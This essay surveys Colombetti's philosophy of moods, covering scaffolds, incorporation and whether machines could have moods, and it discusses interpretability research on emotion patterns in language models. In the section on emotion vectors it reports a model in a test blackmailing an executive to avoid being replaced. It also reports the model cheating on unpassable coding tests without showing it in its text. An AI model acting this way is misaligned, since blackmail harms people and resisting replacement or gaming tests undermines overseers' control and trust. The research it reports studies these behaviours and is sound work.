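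Culture also affects what people do about their moods. North Americans tend to see anger as harmful but sometimes useful, since it can move a person to act against unfairness. They do not always try to control it. Tibetans regard it as always harmful and have developed meditations on compassion to weaken it. Colombetti thinks people mostly pick up such habits without noticing, by mimicking the faces and postures of those around them.

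The studies support these causal claims fairly well, though many concern emotions more than moods. There is less evidence that culture shapes how moods show in the body. Colombetti notes that joining the thumb and index finger in a ring means "OK" in North America and "zero" or "worthless" in parts of France, and suggests that a French person might make the sign as part of a pessimistic mood. But he might equally make it in a good mood, such as when he is enjoying a friend's bad film.

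*Situating Moods* (2017) connects moods with surroundings in another way. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, it links emotions to a situation and moods to the wider context. Whether an emotion changes a person's mood might then depend on what she picks out as the situation and what she leaves as context.

### Pizza, handbags and playlists

People also arrange their surroundings to change how they feel. Colombetti calls the things they rely on "scaffolds", a word developmental psychologists first used for the help adults give children learning a skill. She chooses bright clothes or a citrus perfume in the morning to cheer herself up. Others put on music before a dinner party, or carry old photographs and lucky charms in a handbag. She describes a home as a large "affective niche" with smaller ones inside it, such as a kitchen for comforting food and a living room for lounging. She compares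 this to a beaver building a dam and then living in the conditions the dam creates.

Colombetti and Krueger sort scaffolds along dimensions that they take from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. One is trust, which for a map means believing that it is accurate and for a playlist means being confident that it will have a certain effect, for example during a workout. An occasional holiday ranks low on this scale, and a substance that someone is addicted to ranks at the top. Another dimension is how far repeated use has adapted a resource to one person, as with a cook's own knives. Scaffolds also differ in whether one person uses them or a group shares them.

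People can use their surroundings to change their moods. Someone who puts on a record to lift her spirits is doing something about her mood, even if she then has to let the music affect her. Philosophers have often overlooked this and treated moods as things that simply come over people. Psychologists do study how people regulate their moods, but they have tended to focus mainly on what happens in the head, such as rethinking a problem.

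The claim that scaffolds change moods is again causal, and hardly controversial. Colombetti makes the stronger claim that scaffolds make possible moods that people could not otherwise have. The psychologist Robert Thayer had described people as regulating their moods mainly to gain energy or reduce tension. Colombetti objects that she might bake a pizza instead of having a drink because of the feel of the dough and the smell from the oven. This shows that the two activities differ, but not that they lead to different moods, since both might leave her equally relaxed. Music is a better example. Krueger and Colombetti argue that it does more than trigger a feeling, because it also shapes the feeling as the piece unfolds. A listener could hardly have a sadness that swells and subsides in just that way without the piece.

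### Taken into the body

Sometimes a person experiences a scaffold as part of herself. In *Affective Incorporation*, Colombetti (2016) defines incorporation as the body's capacity "to take something else into itself". The standard example is Merleau-Ponty's blind man, who feels the pavement through his cane without attending to the cane as an object. Colombetti applies the idea to a musician who plays to express longing. His attention is on the music and his feelings, and he experiences the instrument as something through which he expresses them, much as a dancer experiences her body.

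Her other example is someone who cares a great deal about clothes. At a party, this person is confident and funny in the right suit but feels out of place in the wrong clothes. The suit is in the background of her experience, unattended like the bodily feelings that Colombetti described in 2011.

In 2017 Colombetti said that the suit becomes part of the wearer's "body image", meaning the wearer's image of how others regard her body. In *Varieties of incorporation* (2023), she refined this by distinguishing three ways of taking an object into one's bodily self, which usually occur together. An object can enter the "body schema", a person's tacit sense of what she can do and perceive, as the cane does. It can also enter the body image or the "seen body". In the talk behind the chapter, released as a podcast under the same title (2024), she explains that the body image is the experience of one's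 body as an object of awareness, while the seen body is the sense of how one appears to others. The new scheme fits the partygoer better, because her confidence depends on how she feels she looks to the other guests, and she can feel this without making her body an object of awareness.

People can incorporate places, as well as things, into their bodily habits. In 2024 Colombetti and a co-author argued that a person's past stays with her partly through such habits, without her having to recall it or tell a story about it. Someone who returns to a childhood home after twenty years may find that she still lifts her feet to the right height on the stairs. When Colombetti spent a term at a university on a steep hill in Hong Kong, it first felt like being inside an Escher drawing. Later she had the routes "in my legs" and expected certain smells near the canteen. This adds to the account of the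 home as a scaffold. A home comforts people partly because of what they have put in it, but also because their bodies have grown used to it.

Claims about incorporation are about experience, so they do not establish what a mood is physically made of. Experimenters can make people feel that a rubber hand is their own, even though it is not part of their body. Conversely, cortisol may be part of stress although nobody experiences it as part of herself. Colombetti keeps to this distinction in 2017 when she says that moods can "experientially incorporate" parts of the world.

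Elsewhere she is willing to make the physical claim too. In *Enactive affectivity, extended*, Colombetti (2015) argues that if enactivism allows living systems to extend beyond the organism, it must allow affectivity to do the same, and might allow moods to as well. She and Zavala see no principled reason to exclude an environmental process that is closely integrated with the body and helps to maintain an emotional condition. They suggest that hormone patches and musical instruments, for example, might qualify.

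An improvising saxophonist grieving for a friend probably comes closest to having a mood that extends beyond the body. What she plays affects how she feels, and how she feels affects what she plays next, so the loop passes Clark's test. In 2015, Colombetti and Tom Roberts concluded that the saxophone can be part of how she expresses her mood. They were less sure that it could be part of the feeling itself, because how matter gives rise to consciousness remains unexplained.

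## What an artificial system would need to have moods or feelings

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a robot body with wheels and cameras might be enough for cognition. In a 2024 interview, Colombetti contrasted his view with the enactive one, on which "not any kind of embodiment will do". She stressed the role of hormones and the immune system, which robots lack. She had made a similar point about people when netn.fi asked her about head transplants, guessing that the resulting person might have different moods if the new body had changed their hormonal profile.

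Colombetti's papers on moods and bodily feelings do not discuss machines. In 2017 she restricted her argument to human moods, though she added in a note that she does not think only humans have them. Any requirements for machines are therefore inferences from her accounts, which do not all imply the same requirements.

### What her accounts imply

On the 2011 account, people mostly feel their bodies as the medium through which they deal with the world, and these feelings can affect how a situation appears to them. A machine with such feelings would need a body that played the same part in its experience, and having a temperature sensor does not show that it has such a body. Suppose a delivery robot slows down when its motor reaches 70 degrees. The heat changes the robot's speed but need not change how the street appears to it, if anything appears to it at all. Engineers could also make the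 robot rate a kerb as riskier when its battery is low. Its physical state would then affect its assessment of its surroundings, as tiredness might affect how a cyclist sees a dog. That effect alone would not show that the robot felt anything, just as it would not show that the cyclist did.

A chatbot's descriptions of itself are even weaker evidence. Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, so they can convincingly describe a tight chest without having a body. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) mention that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

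The 2017 account is about what human moods consist of. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, can accept it and still hold that machines could have moods. A water clock consists partly of water, but other clocks work without it. Likewise, cortisol could be part of stress in humans while something else played the same role in a machine. Stress hormones vary even between species, since rats rely mainly on corticosterone rather than cortisol.

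The functionalist would still have to find something that did everything the body does in human moods. A single number labelled "stress" in a program does very little of what cortisol does in the body. If Colombetti is right about human moods, artificial ones would be possible but harder to build than they look.

To rule out nonliving machines altogether, Colombetti needs the enactive premise that minds require life. She first told netn.fi that "life is sufficient for mind", which doesn't exclude machines because there might be other ways of having a mind. But she also said in the interview that "cognition requires the whole living organism", which does exclude them. Her reason is that nothing matters to nonliving things.

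This premise does not exclude all artificial systems. Enactivists define life by how a system is organised, not by its chemistry. If engineers built something that continually produced itself and regulated the conditions of its own survival, an enactivist might have to count it as alive. In *Can Artificial Systems Have Genuine Emotions?*, the abstract of a 2016 talk on Colombetti's theory, Klein asks how artificial systems might realise autonomy and sense-making, and what kind of emotions they might have if they cannot have genuine ones.

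Whether a machine has a mood is also a separate question from whether it feels one. Colombetti and Zavala hold that a person can be stressed without feeling it. If they are right, proving that a machine is not conscious would not settle whether it could be stressed.

### Anger and mood without a body

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, criticises what he calls the naïve argument, that machines cannot have emotions because emotions require a capacity to feel and machines cannot feel. He takes the hardest case, a "dry machine" with no organic parts, and asks whether anything in the nature of an emotion prevents it from having one.

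His answer depends on the emotion. He argues that a judgement is essential to anger, but that the way anger feels and its effects on the body are not. A machine with artificial general intelligence could make the judgement and so be angry, but it could not be in a rage, because he thinks rage requires a feeling. He bases the argument on emotion regulation, which might support it because a woman whose colleague has taken credit for her work, for example, may keep her voice level and her pulse steady and still be angry with the colleague.

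Colombetti could accept part of this argument, since she also thinks people can have emotions without feeling them. But anger may change the rest of the body even when the pulse stays steady, and keeping calm may itself take bodily effort. The argument is also hard to extend to moods. Anger at a colleague can involve a judgement about what he did, but irritability is not about anything in particular, so it is unclear what the judgement would be.

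A theory from computational neuroscience suits moods better. In 2016 Eran Eldar and colleagues proposed that mood reflects whether things have lately been going better or worse than expected. The difference between an outcome and what the learner expected is called a prediction error, and mood is roughly a running average of recent prediction errors. In a simple form:

new mood = old mood + *r* × (prediction error − old mood)

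Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older outcomes lose their influence on mood. If *r* is 0.2 and mood starts at zero, three outcomes that are each one point better than expected raise it to 0.2, then 0.36, then about 0.49. A mood of this sort is not about any one outcome. It is useful because an animal that has found three bushes fuller of berries than it expected can reasonably expect more from the fourth. Eldar and colleagues add that mood affects how good later outcomes seem, so a good mood can sustain itself for a while.

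A few lines of code can compute such an average, so if a mood is only that, many simple programs could have one. Someone sympathetic to Colombetti would reply that the formula captures one thing moods do and leaves out the rest, such as the heaviness of being down. They could add that an outcome is good for the program only because a programmer gave it a high score, whereas berries are good for an animal because it would otherwise starve. The first reply should worry a functionalist, who also needs to say how much of what a mood does a machine must reproduce. The second will persuade only people who already agree that things matter to a system because it has to keep itself alive.

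### Emotion vectors in a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something like emotions inside one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. Each story had to convey the emotion without naming it, through such things as the character's actions, physical sensations and body language. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result was an "emotion vector" for each word, a pattern of activity that goes with an emotion such as desperation or calm.

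The patterns respond to what a situation means. In one test, a user writes that he feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" pattern grew stronger.

The patterns also affect behaviour. In another test, an early version of the model played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced by a newer system. It learned from the emails that the executive in charge was having an affair, and it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the rate rose to 72 per cent. When they strengthened "calm" instead, it fell to zero. The team also set programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one transcript, "desperate" activity rose as attempts failed and fell once a cheat had worked. Strengthening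 the pattern made cheating much more common, sometimes without any sign of desperation in the text. So a model's wording can fail to reveal an internal state that affects what it does, and it can also describe things that do not exist, such as the blazer.

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning emotion-like behaviour that these patterns help produce. They do not claim that it feels anything, and they point out that it has no heart rate, hormones or face. The model has learned from text that a pounding heart goes with fear. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated part of the study on a version of Google's Gemma 2 not trained to act as an assistant. He found a similar ordering of emotions from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for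 Claude. A model can evidently acquire this structure just by learning to predict text. This fits the conclusion of *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) that the strongest evidence concerns "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

The study offers less support for moods than for emotions. The patterns mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a detector to identify a speaker's lasting emotional state, even when the speaker did not express it. It worked well on their own dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They suggest that a lasting state might be implicit in the stored results of earlier processing, which a model uses to produce each new word.

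Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that this store can carry such a trace. They had seven models describe two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They then ran the finished text through the model again, adding a pleasant or unpleasant pattern to its activity during the passages about one zone, so that the stored results changed but the words did not. Then they switched the pattern off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. In five of the seven models, a more pleasant pattern reliably made that zone a more likely choice.

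This resembles a mood because a hidden state outlasts its cause and influences a later choice. It is also a little like the cyclist's fear, in which her own weakness makes the dog look menacing. But the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and it equally changed the models' predictions about a person who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models treat the state as a property of the zone rather than a record of how they themselves felt there. The cyclist, by contrast, could expect the dog to look less menacing to a stronger rider.

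The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the term "functional emotions" for reasons closer to Colombetti's. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they argue that an emotion reorganises a whole system. In fear, for example, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act. Unlike Colombetti, they would accept such a reorganisation in any material, and they think that a group of people under threat can have a collective emotion. Their claim that nothing similar happens in Claude goes further than the evidence, because the Anthropic team mainly measured what the model produced and did not test whether the "desperate" pattern narrows what it draws on. Goldenberg and Gross point out that each step of the model's computation has a fixed structure, but the parts of the earlier text that have most influence still vary with context.

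Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews the Anthropic study and two others and concludes that researchers have not yet tested key features of pleasant and unpleasant states in language models. He also thinks that the studies' methods do not adequately distinguish such states from preferences, value judgements or role-play. In one of the studies, Ren and colleagues showed a model transcripts of two conversations as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". A model could answer consistently by judging which conversation sounds nicer. The same models' ratings of single conversations agreed only moderately with the comparisons (average correlation 0.47).

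### A gloomy agent and a robot short of power

Suppose a company leaves a language-model agent to repair a program overnight. The tests keep failing, and by morning the agent has written in its log that nothing will ever work. When someone then asks it to draft a picnic invitation, it adds that few people are likely to come. Another company puts a robot on a remote hillside to inspect a fence. The robot has to find sunlight to charge its battery, keep its motors cool and replace its own worn parts from a store of spares. After a week of cloud, it moves slowly, avoids slopes and turns back from anything unfamiliar.

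Experiments have produced something close to the agent's bad night. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models number puzzles that had no solution and told them seven times that their answers were wrong. More than 70 per cent of these conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B contained strongly distressed text, compared with less than 1 per cent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Further training on only 280 pairs of responses reduced the share of Gemma's responses that were highly frustrated from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent across all the tests.

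Despair about failing tests is about something specific, so it resembles an emotion more than a mood. The remark about the picnic looks more like a mood, but the agent might be continuing in the tone of its own log. An engineer could check by rewriting the log in neutral words but keeping the failures. If the pessimism disappeared, it had depended on the wording. If it remained, the agent would be doing roughly what Eldar and colleagues describe, lowering its general expectations after a run of bad outcomes, and a functionalist might call that a mood.

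Colombetti's accounts give much less reason to do so. A person who had spent the night this way would be short of sleep, and would probably still be gloomy even if someone tidied up her notes. The agent has no such bodily condition. The processors it runs on may get hot, but their heat doesn't affect how it handles the picnic. The failures don't threaten the agent either, since it gets the same electricity whether the tests pass or not.

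The robot fits her accounts better, although it writes nothing gloomy. Its shortage of power affects many of its parts at once, lasts for days and changes how it responds to both slopes and strange objects. The clouds also make it harder for the robot to keep running. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed similar machines in 2019. They suggested giving robots soft, vulnerable bodies and making them keep their own condition within safe limits, so that events around them would have consequences for the robots themselves.

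An enactivist can object that the robot maintains itself but does not produce itself. Its spare parts come from a factory, and someone can recharge and restart it a month after its battery runs flat, whereas a bacterium that stops renewing itself dies. How serious the objection is depends on why being alive is thought to matter. If the reason is that an organism can lose everything by failing to look after itself, engineers could build a robot that breaks down permanently when it runs out of power. That robot would still fall short if the reason is that an organism produces itself. Even if the original robot has something like a mood, its caution does not show that it feels its battery running down.

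### Machines as scaffolds for human moods

A machine can affect a person's mood without having moods of its own. In *Affective artificial agents as sui generis affective artifacts*, Facchin and Zanotti extend work by Colombetti and others on the objects people use to manage their feelings to Pepper, a robot that adjusts its behaviour to its user's apparent mood, and Replika, a companion chatbot.

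Such a system can adapt closely to one person. Replika, for example, stores facts about its user, such as that he hates broccoli and usually works late, and uses them in later conversations. This places it close to a cook's own knives on the dimensions that Colombetti and Krueger use to classify scaffolds. People can also rely on it heavily. One user described the relationship as "like a wife kind of thing".

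Facchin and Zanotti argue that people do not experience these systems as part of themselves, as they might a treasured ring, because the systems display a kind of agency. A chatbot replies to its user, unlike a ring or a saxophone. It can still be a scaffold in Colombetti's sense, because she counts people as scaffolds too, and a friend can cheer someone up without feeling like part of that person.

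Unlike a saxophone or a friend, a chatbot works by simulating emotions, which Facchin and Zanotti think raises ethical problems. Replika presents itself as "the AI companion who cares", and a user who relies on it for comfort may be relying on that being true. Someone who plays a record to lift her spirits does not need to believe that it cares about her.
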